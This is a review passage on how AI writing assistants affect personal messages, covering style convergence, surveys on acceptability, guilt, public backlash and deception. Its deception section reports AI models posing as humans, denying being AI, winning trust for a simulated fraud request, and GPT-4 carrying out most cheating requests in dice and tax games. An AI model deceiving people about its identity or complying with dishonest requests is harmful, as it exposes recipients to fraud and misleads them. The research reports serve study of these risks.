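Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of what happens when many people keep writing with the same assistant. A writer's style is a set of probabilities, such as the chance that a message ends with "lots of love". Each writer i has a preferred style, r_i, which never changes, and the assistant has a style q. With every round of writing, the writer moves part of the way towards

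(1 − λ) r_i + λ q

where λ is the writer's conformity, from 0 (ignoring the assistant's style) to 1 (adopting it completely). In the long run, the difference between two equally conforming writers shrinks to (1 − λ) times what it was.

Suppose that without the assistant, Maya would end 80% of her messages with "lots of love" and Tom would end 20% of his that way. If the assistant uses the phrase 50% of the time and λ is 0.5 for both people, Maya ends up at 65% and Tom at 35%, which halves the gap between them. Retraining the assistant on its users' writing doesn't change this gap, though it can shift the percentage towards which everyone moves.

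Personalisation changes how much the gap shrinks. In the model, each writer gets a separate assistant that keeps learning from a mixture of texts, with a share ρ from that writer and the rest from everyone. The gap then shrinks to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times its original size.

| Assistant | Maya | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 2/3 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 points |
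| Fully personalised, ρ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why people would choose to conform. In the model, a writer gains clarity from using the shared style (b), loses something by departing from her preferred style (c), and values being different from other writers (θ). If these values are the same for everyone and b is larger than 2θ, the best conformity for each writer and for the whole group are:

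Best for herself: λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)

Best for everyone: λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c)

With b = 4, c = 2 and θ = 1, each writer chooses 0.6, although the group would be better off at 0.5. When Maya adopts the shared style, she considers that she will stand out less, but not that everyone else will stand out less from her. Each writer can therefore benefit from the assistant while the group loses more variety than it would choose to. If nobody cares about being different (θ = 0), the level each writer chooses is also the best level for the group, and the convergence is useful standardisation.

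How far this applies to personal messages depends on what people value. Tom presumably wants Maya to sound like herself, and hardly cares whether she sounds different from other people he knows. The numbers in the researchers' simulations are also illustrative, so they don't predict how much variety people will lose.

The assumption that preferences never change matters more. It excludes the possibility, raised by the podcast studies, that people adopt the assistant's words as their own. If Maya grew to like its phrases, even a fully personalised assistant would preserve her new taste rather than her old one. Personalisation would also need to involve more than telling the assistant to keep her voice, since that instruction did not prevent most of the loss in Malik and Awan's tests.

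### Whether bluntness with chatbots carries over to people

People may also pick up habits from the way they address a chatbot. *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that some professionals say prompt-like commands have entered their conversations with other people. This would have the opposite effect to smart replies, which tend to make messages more positive.

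In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such a carry-over "norm leakage". Their paper proposes a hypothesis and reviews earlier research, but contains no new data. They reason that a chatbot obeys curt orders without taking offence, so its users get used to leaving out courtesies. Flattering chatbots could make this worse because they rarely object.

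The most relevant of the cited experiments, by Tey and colleagues, had 1,261 participants. All of them worked with the same GPT-4 model, but some thought it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI made more demanding requests and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24).

This small effect supports part of the hypothesis by showing that what people believe about one partner can affect how they treat the next person. But the harshness may have a cause other than a habit of bluntness. Participants who talked to the AI also showed less positive emotion, so a worse mood may have made them judge harshly. Talking to "Alex" may also have made the other group kinder than usual.

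None of the participants in these experiments wrote to a friend. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that blunt habits may not carry over from chatbots to people, especially in close relationships, and that some people may practise patience with AI instead. To test whether the habits carry over, researchers would need to follow people for months and compare how they write to chatbots with how they write to friends.

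### Writers who benefit

Some writers want a more standard style. For people writing in a second language, some of the features that make their writing recognisable are mistakes they would gladly lose. The Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, many of whom probably learned English as a second language, took an average of 180 seconds to finish with AI and 278 without it, a saving of 35%. The Americans saved about 30%, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions, which may mean they found them more useful, even though the suggestions suited their lives less well.

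Yakura and colleagues point out that AI makes formal English easier for non-native speakers, but that using words known as signs of AI may now make them look less competent.

An assistant that corrects spelling could help dyslexic writers a great deal, and Malik and Awan's results suggest that they would keep most of their style. When the assistant corrected only grammar and spelling in the blog posts, the simpler attribution program lost 5 points of accuracy, compared with 38.5 after a full rewrite. With a conventional grammar corrector, LUAR lost 15 points instead of 66.5. These figures come from bloggers in general, and a text with many errors would need more changes. Writers who struggle to put a sentence together may also need a rewrite, and would then lose as much of their style as anyone else.

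## Surveys, interviews and public cases on what people accept

Some uses of AI are easy to excuse. The artist Olivia Tai and Scott Claessens, one of the British researchers who studied AI-written love letters, told ABC News that people might reasonably use AI for personal messages if they are dyslexic or their partner has a different native language. Surveys and interviews can show which other uses people accept. They cover many more kinds of message than an experiment can, but they record what people say they would do or feel, which may differ from what they actually do or feel.

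### Expectations for oneself and for others

*People have different expectations for their own versus others' use* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys about AI tools that alter text, voice or video. In August 2021, 477 British adults saw six examples, such as a writing assistant that changes the content of an email. They all rated how acceptable it would be to use each tool openly and secretly, and how likely they and other people were to use it. A year later, 765 American adults answered similar questions, but each person rated either open or secret use, and either their own use or other people's.

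| Average rating | UK, 2021 (1 to 5) | US, 2022 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of open use | 3.41 | 56.9 |
| Acceptability of secret use | 2.72 | 53.6 |
| Likelihood of using it oneself | 2.80 | 40.4 |
| Likelihood that others will use it | 3.73 | 71.4 |

The British participants clearly preferred open use to secret use. Among the Americans, who could not compare the two, the difference was only 3.3 points and could be due to chance. People seem to value openness when reminded of the alternative, but they don't seem to judge secret use much more harshly when they see it on its own. A sender about to paste a chatbot's text into a message may not think about disclosure either.

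The gap between oneself and others was large in both surveys. In an early version of the paper, *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) concluded that people "overestimate" how much others use AI. In the final version, published in the *British Journal of Psychology* in 2024, they used the same data but said only that people expect others to use AI more, and acknowledged that they had no figures on actual use. A September 2026 news report, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), describes this 2024 article rather than a new study.

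Both samples were representative, so if everyone predicted accurately, the averages for "you" and "others" should have been about the same. But a gap between them doesn't prove that people predicted wrongly, so the more cautious wording is right. Someone can give a high answer to "How likely are others to use such technology?" simply because somebody surely will. In Zhu and Molnar's later experiments, people seemed, if anything, to underestimate how many people close to them used chatbots for messages.

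The Americans were stricter with themselves than with others, rating the acceptability of their own use at 52.9 and other people's at 57.6. "Double standard" is therefore also a slightly misleading name for these results, since it usually means being more lenient with oneself. Purcell and colleagues suggest that participants may have played down their own future use to protect their reputation.

Americans who found a tool 10 points more acceptable expected to use it 7.8 points more themselves, but expected others to use it only 3.4 points more. The early version of the paper presents this as a sign that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. A more innocent explanation is that people's opinions are a better guide to their own behavior than to that of strangers.

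Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither specified whether "others" meant friends, colleagues or strangers.

### Tasks that call for sincerity

In *What if I Use Help for This?*, Wei, Kang and Liu asked 114 Americans about 25 things that close friends do for each other. Each participant rated three of these tasks from 1 to 7 on how important it is that the friend acts out of sincere effort, and on how subjective the task is, meaning how much it depends on feeling and personal judgement rather than facts and rules. Participants also rated how inappropriate it would be for the friend to get help from AI, or from people in an online community such as Reddit.

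| What the friend does | Importance of sincerity | Subjectivity | Inappropriate with AI | Inappropriate with people online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a romantic partner | 5.29 | 6.21 | 5.55 | 5.82 |
| Writes supportive messages when you are in need | 5.88 | 6.00 | 5.34 | 4.53 |
| Writes a birthday card | 4.82 | 5.55 | 5.14 | 5.09 |
| Writes a letter of gratitude | 5.73 | 5.07 | 3.90 | 3.37 |
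| Recommends jobs that suit your skills | 6.00 | 4.45 | 3.45 | 3.36 |
| Gives advice on financial goals | 5.71 | 3.93 | 3.00 | 3.39 |
| Recommends a news story | 4.46 | 5.00 | 2.85 | 2.62 |

The more sincerity a task needed, and the more subjective it was, the less appropriate participants found AI help. The researchers' statistical model predicts the rating for AI as

1.00 + 0.25 × sincerity + 0.31 × subjectivity

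A task that scores 4 on both has a predicted rating of 3.24, just on the acceptable side of the midpoint, and one that scores 6 on both has a predicted rating of 4.36.

People can accept AI help even with tasks they think require sincerity. Participants thought recommending jobs to a friend needed as much sincere effort as anything on the list, yet they didn't much mind a friend using AI to do it. A friend who cares will want to find the best job, even if AI suggests it. But in a message of comfort, the friend's own feeling is much of what the recipient wants. The British experiments on AI users' reputations fit this pattern. According to Collins, people judged AI users most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows.

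Only 10 to 16 people rated each task, so individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern. The gap between a birthday card and a letter of gratitude, for example, could easily be due to chance. Sincerity and subjectivity together explained only about 11% of the variation in the ratings for AI. Most of the disagreement about what is appropriate therefore had other causes, possibly including differences between participants.

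### Guilt among senders

In five experiments reported in *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026), hundreds of participants imagined sending loved ones heartfelt messages, such as birthday cards and love letters. They felt guiltier when they imagined AI writing the message than when they imagined writing it themselves.

In *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026) attribute the guilt to dishonesty, because the sender takes credit for someone else's words. Their comparisons support this. Participants felt no guilt about a card with a preprinted message, which nobody expects the sender to have written. They felt as guilty about a message that a friend had secretly written as about one by AI. Guilt was also weaker when the message never reached the recipient, which should have made little difference if senders felt guilty mainly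 about being lazy.

Senders felt guiltier about using AI when writing to someone close to them than when writing to an acquaintance. This is one of the few findings that directly compare close and distant relationships, and it suggests that friendship doesn't make senders feel freer to use AI.

If dishonesty is the cause, Maya should feel better once she tells Tom about the chatbot. But recipients in other experiments still thought less of senders who admitted using AI, so Tom may still be unhappy. In ABC News, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests imagining whether you would be comfortable telling your partner that AI wrote your wedding vows. This test is a good way to notice a deception, but a partner may be disappointed even by something the sender is comfortable admitting.

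Hass told ABC News that earlier experience with AI made no difference to how guilty participants felt. That counts against the idea that guilt wears off with familiarity, but their earlier experience may not have included using AI for love letters. Dodson and Henniger (2026), however, found in *Guilt In the Use of Generative AI By University Students* that students who used AI more for schoolwork felt less guilty about it. Regular use may have reduced their guilt, or guilt may have kept other students from using AI.

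The experiments measured imagined guilt, and people who would feel guilty may write their own messages instead. But there is some evidence of guilt among actual users. In a May survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of American chatbot users said they sometimes felt they were cheating, though the question covered every kind of use. Tai has also set up a box for anonymous AI confessions in several American cities. "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text", one person wrote. Another had used AI for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday. The confessions show that some people use AI despite feeling uneasy about it, but they can't show how common guilt is, because the box attracts people with something to confess.

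### Polls on cards, romance and email

Pollsters seldom ask about specific kinds of personal message. National polls almost never cover condolences or break-up texts, which matter most to the people involved. Pollsters have asked more about greeting cards. TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards* (November 2026) reported that one in eight of 2,000 British adults had used AI to help write sentimental messages in cards. Some of them may only have asked for ideas.

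The survey evidence on romance is weaker. In an older British poll reported by HuffPost UK, 58% said they would be offended to learn that a machine had written a love note they received, while a third of young singles planned to use AI to improve their dating profiles. CMOtech US's *AI in love lives* (2026) reports a survey by the company Use Postal of 1,000 Americans in relationships. It found that 22% thought AI could help their relationship, and that 16% had left a partner, or would leave one, for using AI-generated advice. The second figure combines people who had left with people who said they would, so it may make the reaction look more common than it is.

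In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 Americans how they would react to learning afterwards that AI had been involved in seven situations, none of which was a personal message. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports that 71% would think less of a political candidate who had used AI to help write a speech they liked, but only 38% would like a song less if AI had created it. Politicians have long used speechwriters, so using someone else's words can't by itself explain the reaction to speeches. Voters may want a speech to show what the candidate believes, while listeners can enjoy a song without caring what its maker felt. If so, people should react to a love letter written with AI more as they would to the speech.

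Americans are increasingly using AI for writing in general. In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share who never use it to write fell from 60% to 51% in the year after August 2025, while the share who use it weekly rose from 12% to 17%. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), however, only 8% of those who used AI to write had sent whole texts without editing them, while half had used it to generate ideas.

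Resistance to AI-written email seems to have grown at the same time. In an earlier YouGov poll, *AI Uses*, 20% of respondents had used AI to write an email to someone and 44% would not consider it. By April 2026, the share who had done so was still 20%, but the share who would not consider it had risen to 52%. The share who hadn't tried it but would consider it fell from 29% to 23%, so some undecided people may have decided against it. YouGov asked only some of its respondents the April question, so part of the change could be due to chance.

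Answers also depend heavily on what a question brings to mind. In another YouGov poll, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without oversight. This goes further than having AI draft an email, yet more people were willing to accept it than had used AI for an email. They may have been thinking of delivery companies and dentists rather than friends.

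YouGov reports that the people who use AI to write are mostly not the least confident writers. This suggests that poor writers, who have the best excuse for using AI, are not its main users.

### Why people ask for advice but write their own words

Wan and Hwang interviewed people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, about AI advice. Interviewees were content to let AI word their messages to bosses or tutors, because they wanted to be polite and avoid mistakes. For messages to friends, partners and family, they usually wanted ideas from AI and wrote the words themselves. They found AI's wording artificial and often not quite what they meant. One man said that he "could have said those words myself" but that AI gave him a new perspective.

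People usually began by asking AI to explain what had happened and what the other person might be thinking. This often calmed them down. They then asked what to do, and some rehearsed the conversation. After a quarrel they wanted analysis and comfort as well as advice, but when planning a surprise for someone they mainly wanted ideas.

Interviewees also had reasons for asking AI rather than a friend. One felt embarrassed to ask people for help, as if he would owe them a favour. Another noticed that friends grew impatient when he repeated himself. Many turned to AI only when they had run out of ideas or found other people's advice unsatisfactory.

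Several people wanted a neutral opinion because their friends and relatives always took their side. This is the least convincing of their reasons, because chatbots often take the user's side too, as Cheng and colleagues found, and still seem objective.

Senders who ask AI for advice but write their own words also avoid what caused guilt in Hass's experiments, which was taking credit for a machine's words. They may still worry about authenticity. One woman said that AI made her seem good at communicating, and wondered whether people would accept her if they saw what she was like without it.

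### Evidence on lasting relationships

Some interviewees believed AI had brought them closer to their families. One woman lost all her money in a scam and felt her parents blamed her. AI suggested that they were worried rather than angry. She later told them how she had felt, which eased the tension. A blind man was heartbroken when his parents refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral. AI suggested they feared that he would be unsafe in the crowd and overwhelmed by grief.

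In both cases, the AI's interpretation of other people was a guess based only on the user's account. The woman could check the guess because she later talked to her parents. Without such a conversation, a kind interpretation may help someone feel better and still be wrong. A few interviewees also thought AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems in a relationship.

About half of the interviewees said AI had made little or no difference to their relationships, though most of this group wanted to keep using it, partly for emotional support. The other half said it had helped, and they tended to use it less over time. Wan and Hwang conclude that these people had learned to manage without it, but they may have used it less because a quarrel had ended or a courtship had succeeded. One interview per person can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers didn't speak to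 the interviewees' partners, parents and friends.

Studies that follow couples or friends over time would provide better evidence, but there are hardly any. There appear to be no published diary studies of AI-written messages between people who know each other, and no long-term studies of how such messages affect a relationship. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but its participants discussed their problems with an AI instead of using it to write to anyone, and the researchers heard from only one side of each relationship.

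Such a study would be hard to interpret without random assignment, because people often turn to AI when things are going badly. Suppose Maya rates her relationship with her partner at 6 out of 7 on ordinary days and 4 after a quarrel. She asks AI for help only after quarrels, and it raises her rating on those days to 4.5. Her diary would show ratings 1.5 points lower on days with AI, even though the AI had helped. Researchers could avoid this mistake by randomly assigning some couples an AI assistant and asking both partners about the relationship for several months.

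### Vanderbilt University's condolence email

Public cases show how people react when real senders use AI, although only cases that provoke a strong reaction become public. In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. A few days later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the shooting and the need to look after one another. A line at the end said that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. The student newspaper, *The Vanderbilt Hustler*, reported this and quoted angry students. One of the administrators who had signed the email then apologised and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgement.

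The email disclosed its use of ChatGPT, so it broke a norm about effort more than one about honesty. Without the disclosure, perhaps few students would have noticed anything. The case is therefore a real-world example of the disclosure penalty and of the incentive to leave the disclosure out.

Students evidently expected someone to have thought about the deaths, even though several people often write an official email together and students hardly expect a personal letter from a dean. Givi and colleagues cite research with a similar result, in which people reacted worst to AI-written messages from an organisation when they expected personal effort, such as when a boss offers sympathy after a tragedy. They reacted much less strongly to AI-written announcements of routine staff changes.

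The Vanderbilt case can't show how much of the anger was about AI. The students were reacting to a shooting at another university, and the email came from an office responsible for inclusion, which made an impersonal message about community look especially bad. ChatGPT was also less than three months old at the time.

### Google's "Dear Sydney" advertisement

In Google's "Dear Sydney" advertisement, which ran during the 2024 Paris Olympics, a father asks Google's assistant, Gemini, to help his daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers objected that a child's fan letter should be in the child's own words. Google replied that Gemini was meant to provide a starting point, but it soon withdrew the advertisement from Olympic coverage.

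Critics of the advertisement disliked the idea that the daughter's own words were not good enough. Newman similarly says in ABC News that imperfections are part of what makes personal messages endearing. The critics can't have been objecting to a lie, since nobody had sent a real letter or deceived a real athlete, and the daughter's admiration is sincere in the advertisement. They also worried because a child learns to express herself by writing such letters, a concern that doesn't arise with adults.

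Google said the advertisement had tested well with viewers before it aired. Test audiences may have liked the story without thinking about the letter, or the critics may have been an outspoken minority. The withdrawal shows that public disapproval was strong enough to embarrass a large company, but not that most viewers shared it. The same caution applies to the Vanderbilt case, since nobody knows how many AI-written condolences and fan letters pleased their recipients and never reached the news.

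### Whether a norm is settling

People most consistently object to AI help with messages meant to show the sender's feelings. Wei's participants disliked it for comforting a friend, Hass's felt guilty about AI-written love letters, and the public criticized Vanderbilt over a message of sympathy and Google over one of admiration. Advice about what to say seems more acceptable, at least to the young people who ask for it, though some Americans say they would leave a partner over it.

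People agree less about how much help is too much and whether a sender has to mention it. The survey questions are usually about "using AI" and don't specify whether it corrected a sentence or wrote the whole message. People also want senders to disclose AI use mainly when they compare disclosure with secrecy. Maya could therefore be fairly sure that Tom wouldn't want a chatbot to write her condolence letter to him, but not that he would expect her to mention that it had reworded a sentence.

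People who disapprove of AI-written messages but believe that everyone else sends them may see little reason not to send them too, and Purcell and colleagues warned in 2023 that such expectations could be self-fulfilling. Disapproval may also fade with experience. In Purcell and colleagues' American survey, people who were 10 points more familiar with the tools rated them about 1.5 points more acceptable, though people who already approved may have tried them more. But widespread use has evidently not removed the worry. Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of Americans expected AI to weaken bonds between people, at a time when 65% had used a chatbot in the past week.

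## Evidence on deception and delegated conversation

An AI-written birthday message may mislead its recipient only about who wrote it. The harm is greater when a message leads someone to trust a person who means to exploit them. The sender, a fraudster who invents a sender, or the company that provides the assistant could use AI to deceive in this way.

### Feeling close to a hidden AI

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested whether AI-written answers can make people feel close to a stranger. In a text exchange of about 15 minutes, 492 students in Germany answered eight questions and read a partner's answer to each. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

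The partners' answers had been written in advance, the human ones by six students and the rest by Google's language model PaLM 2 in the roles of six invented students. Short delays made the exchange seem live. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner from 1 to 9 by choosing a picture of two overlapping circles.

When participants believed they were talking to a person, their average closeness after personal questions was 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the human ones. After small talk, the human answers scored higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

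The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Kleinert and colleagues point out that opening up is risky for a person because the listener may respond coldly or misuse what they learn. Confiding in someone is a sign of trust partly because of that risk. PaLM 2 faced no such risk and had no real memories to reveal, but participants still responded to its answers as if someone had confided in them.

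Because there were only six human partners, the result also depends on how open those six were. They may have been guarded because they wrote their answers in a room with other volunteers, one of whom would later read what they wrote.

Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. Participants who were told this wrote shorter answers but still felt closer to their partner at the end than at the start. According to the paper's full title, AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that the AI's advantage was 0.63 points with a human label and about 0.05 with an AI label. But the difference between these two figures could be due to chance, so the evidence for that claim is weaker than the title suggests.

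This wasn't strictly AI-mediated communication, because PaLM 2 wasn't writing on anyone's behalf. But someone who let a chatbot answer a new match's personal questions would create much the same situation, and the match might grow close to a character who doesn't exist.

### Romance fraud

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied a fraud in which organised gangs build a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of whom were low-level workers, predominantly survivors of human trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mainly through scripted text conversations.

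All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it mainly to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies, as ordinary senders do. None described a fraud that ran entirely on AI. Forced labour was still cheaper, and the gangs left the final request for money to experienced staff. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews can't establish how many gangs use AI.

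Gressel and colleagues then had 22 people, mostly from a university community, exchange WhatsApp messages for seven days with two strangers, one human and one an AI. Participants believed both were human. Both partners tried to win their trust through friendly conversation. Participants trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a hundred studies). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. Participants also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference could be due to chance.

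On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fraudster's request. 46% of participants agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human's, or roughly ten people against four. With numbers this small, the difference is statistically significant only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The apps also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game.

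The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal jobs. Real fraudsters have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. The study therefore can't show that AI is better at fraud than criminals are, but it does show that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week and win real trust. It used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so current models could probably do this at least as well.

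Suspicion did little to protect participants. One asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the denial. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, but by then they knew to look for one. Three widely used automatic filters also failed to correctly flag any of 250 simulated fraud conversations, because they check for abuse or explicit wrongdoing and these messages were kind.

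### Altered faces and lie detection

AI can change how speakers look on a video call without changing their words. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) tested whether this makes lies harder to spot. They showed 2,000 Americans six clips, each about 40 seconds long, of people describing someone they knew. Half of the descriptions were lies. Some clips were unaltered, some used Microsoft Teams effects to smooth the speaker's skin and add a virtual background, and others replaced the speaker with an animated Teams avatar.

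Half of the experiment used a uniform setting, in which each participant saw only one kind of clip. In the mixed setting, each participant saw two of each kind. The table gives trust and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Setting | Unaltered | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the speaker | Uniform | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Trust in the speaker | Mixed | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
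| Confidence in own judgement | Uniform | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Confidence in own judgement | Mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Judged to be telling the truth | Uniform | 59.9% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Judged to be telling the truth | Mixed | 59.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Correct judgements | Uniform | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Correct judgements | Mixed | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |

When only some speakers had avatars, the avatars reduced trust by about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the effect of AI labels on Airbnb profiles. The drop was much smaller when every speaker had one. This pattern extends the replicant effect to video. But participants believed speakers with avatars about as often as those without. They seem to have found avatars off-putting without taking them as a sign of lying.

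When judging the avatars, 17% of participants said they had relied on eye contact, compared with 42% for unaltered clips, and more relied on how fluently the person spoke. Losing eye contact as a cue made participants less confident but didn't change their accuracy, probably because it is a poor guide to lying.

The result is only mildly reassuring. Participants judged 52% to 54% of unaltered clips correctly, and guessing gives 50%, so they had almost no skill to lose. Navajas Fernández and colleagues say their study could detect changes of three to five percentage points but not of one or two, so avatars could have removed most of the small advantage over guessing without the study detecting it.

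### Why visible and hidden AI have different effects

In both the video and text experiments, people trusted a sender less when they noticed AI, but noticing it didn't make them good judges of honesty. The results differ mainly because an avatar is obvious, whereas readers rarely recognise AI-written text. A sender who openly uses an avatar or discloses a chatbot therefore loses some trust, while a fraudster who hides the AI doesn't, and may gain trust if the AI writes warmly.

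The video experiments also didn't test AI help with the content of a lie, the kind of help that matters most in text. The speakers made up their own lies, and the AI changed only their faces. A chatbot can make a lie more detailed and consistent, and participants relied more on those qualities when they couldn't see a face. The finding that avatars don't impair lie detection is therefore weak evidence of how well people detect lies that an AI has written.

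### Honesty when a machine does the lying

Ordinary senders may also become less honest when a machine does the writing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a dice game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The table gives approximate results from two studies with 1,398 participants in total.

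| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving a machine exact rules | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train a machine | 50% |
| By setting a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit | 15% |

People cheated more when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie and still think of themselves as honest. The dial may explain some of the difference, since people who chose a middle setting may not have regarded it as cheating.

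People usually instruct a messaging assistant in words, and the results were less dramatic with written instructions. In a third study, 390 people wrote dice-game instructions for both a human and an AI. Participants reported that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate with exact rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human. This result doesn't support Zoe Rahwan's suggestion, in the institute's announcement, that AI may lead people to request things they wouldn't ask of other humans.

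The larger difference was in how often helpers carried out requests to cheat. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for full cheating in the dice game, while human helpers carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for following instructions. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, GPT-4 carried out 61% and human helpers 26%. If 15 of every 100 people asked for full cheating in the dice game, human helpers would carry out about 6 of those requests and GPT-4 about 14. An assistant can therefore increase dishonesty even if its users are no more dishonest than before.

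If Maya asked her sister to write Tom a false excuse for missing his party, the sister might refuse, or at least ask why. A chatbot would be less likely to do either. Maya might also send Tom something untrue without asking for a lie or deciding to deceive him. When she asked for a warmer birthday message, the rewrite included a line saying she had been thinking of him.

It is uncertain how far the dice game results apply to friendship. Participants who cheated took a few cents from a research budget, whereas lying to a friend could hurt someone they care about. That might make people more careful, but they also tell friends small lies to spare their feelings. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse dishonest requests more often. A better test would have people delegate real excuses or apologies and then check which statements were true.

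### Assistants that converse in a user's name

In May 2024, Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating app Bumble, imagined a more complete form of delegation, an AI "dating concierge" that would go on dates with other people's concierges and then recommend a few people to meet (Fortune, 2024). Global Dating Insights describes a version in which the assistants handle the awkward early conversation before their users take over.

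The products dating companies announced in 2026 were more modest. Bumble's assistant, Bee, learns what users want and suggests matches, and AI Magazine (2026) notes that the related Dates feature does not write messages for members. The Next Web (2026) reports that Tinder uses personal questions and access to users' photos to improve its matches, while Grindr's Edge subscription summarises past chats. Some apps also suggest opening lines, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026). But the digital rights group EFF reports that Grindr wants its chatbot to message other AI agents on users' behalf in the coming years.

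People can already delegate their messages to AI without waiting for dating apps to offer it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, can send messages through email, WhatsApp and Telegram, and people can also copy and paste replies from a chatbot. In naTemat's *ChatGPT odpowiada za mnie na Tinderze, faceci są zachwyceni*, a Polish news article, a 41-year-old divorced mother called Emilia explains that she has ChatGPT answer her Tinder matches because she has no time for hours of chat. The headline quotes a compliment on what an interesting person she is, though the compliment was partly a response to ChatGPT's writing.

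No experiment appears to have measured yet how both sides react when an assistant represents its user to friends or dates. The closest studies concern other settings. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had students use OpenClaw for five tasks, but with invented documents and a test email account, so no friend received anything. In *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), a device spared people the awkwardness of speaking up in a live discussion by speaking for them, but it made only points they had written and confirmed.

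Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, studied something closer to an assistant that imitates its user. They had a language model read the meeting transcripts and chats of 20 people at one organisation and score each person's communication style on a standard questionnaire. An AI then used these profiles to answer invented work messages as that person. On the whole, participants preferred these answers to generic ones and to answers based on their self-ratings, though preferences varied a lot between people and situations.

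The model consistently rated people higher on socially desirable traits than they rated themselves. An assistant with this bias could make Maya seem more pleasant than she is and unintentionally mislead Tom. The participants may also have been too modest, and some changed their self-ratings after seeing the model's evidence. Only the people being imitated judged the answers. Colleagues who know how someone talks might have judged them differently.

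Recipients may also feel obliged to be polite to an assistant. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes how members of existing social groups came to treat a personalised agent as someone they could address. It also cites research on discussion groups in which one participant felt bad after the group ignored the AI. If Maya's assistant wrote to Tom every day, he might spend time answering out of courtesy while Maya spent none.

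### Senders, fraudsters and providers

The evidence of deliberate deception is strongest for fraudsters. People inside fraud operations describe using AI, and a small experiment suggests that AI can win the trust these frauds depend on. Nobody has measured how much more money victims lose because of AI.

There is good evidence that ordinary senders can pass off AI-written text as their own, but much less that AI makes them lie more about anything else. The dice and tax games show how AI might have that effect. Cases like Emilia's show that some people let AI speak for them, though she did so because she lacked time rather than because she wanted to exploit anyone.

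In experiments with biased autocomplete, researchers secretly shifted what people wrote and thought, which suggests that providers could do the same. None of the research here shows a company deliberately doing this to personal messages. According to EFF, a complaint by the privacy group noyb accuses Bumble of processing personal data without a proper legal basis for its AI Icebreaker feature. This is a serious privacy allegation, but it doesn't concern manipulation.

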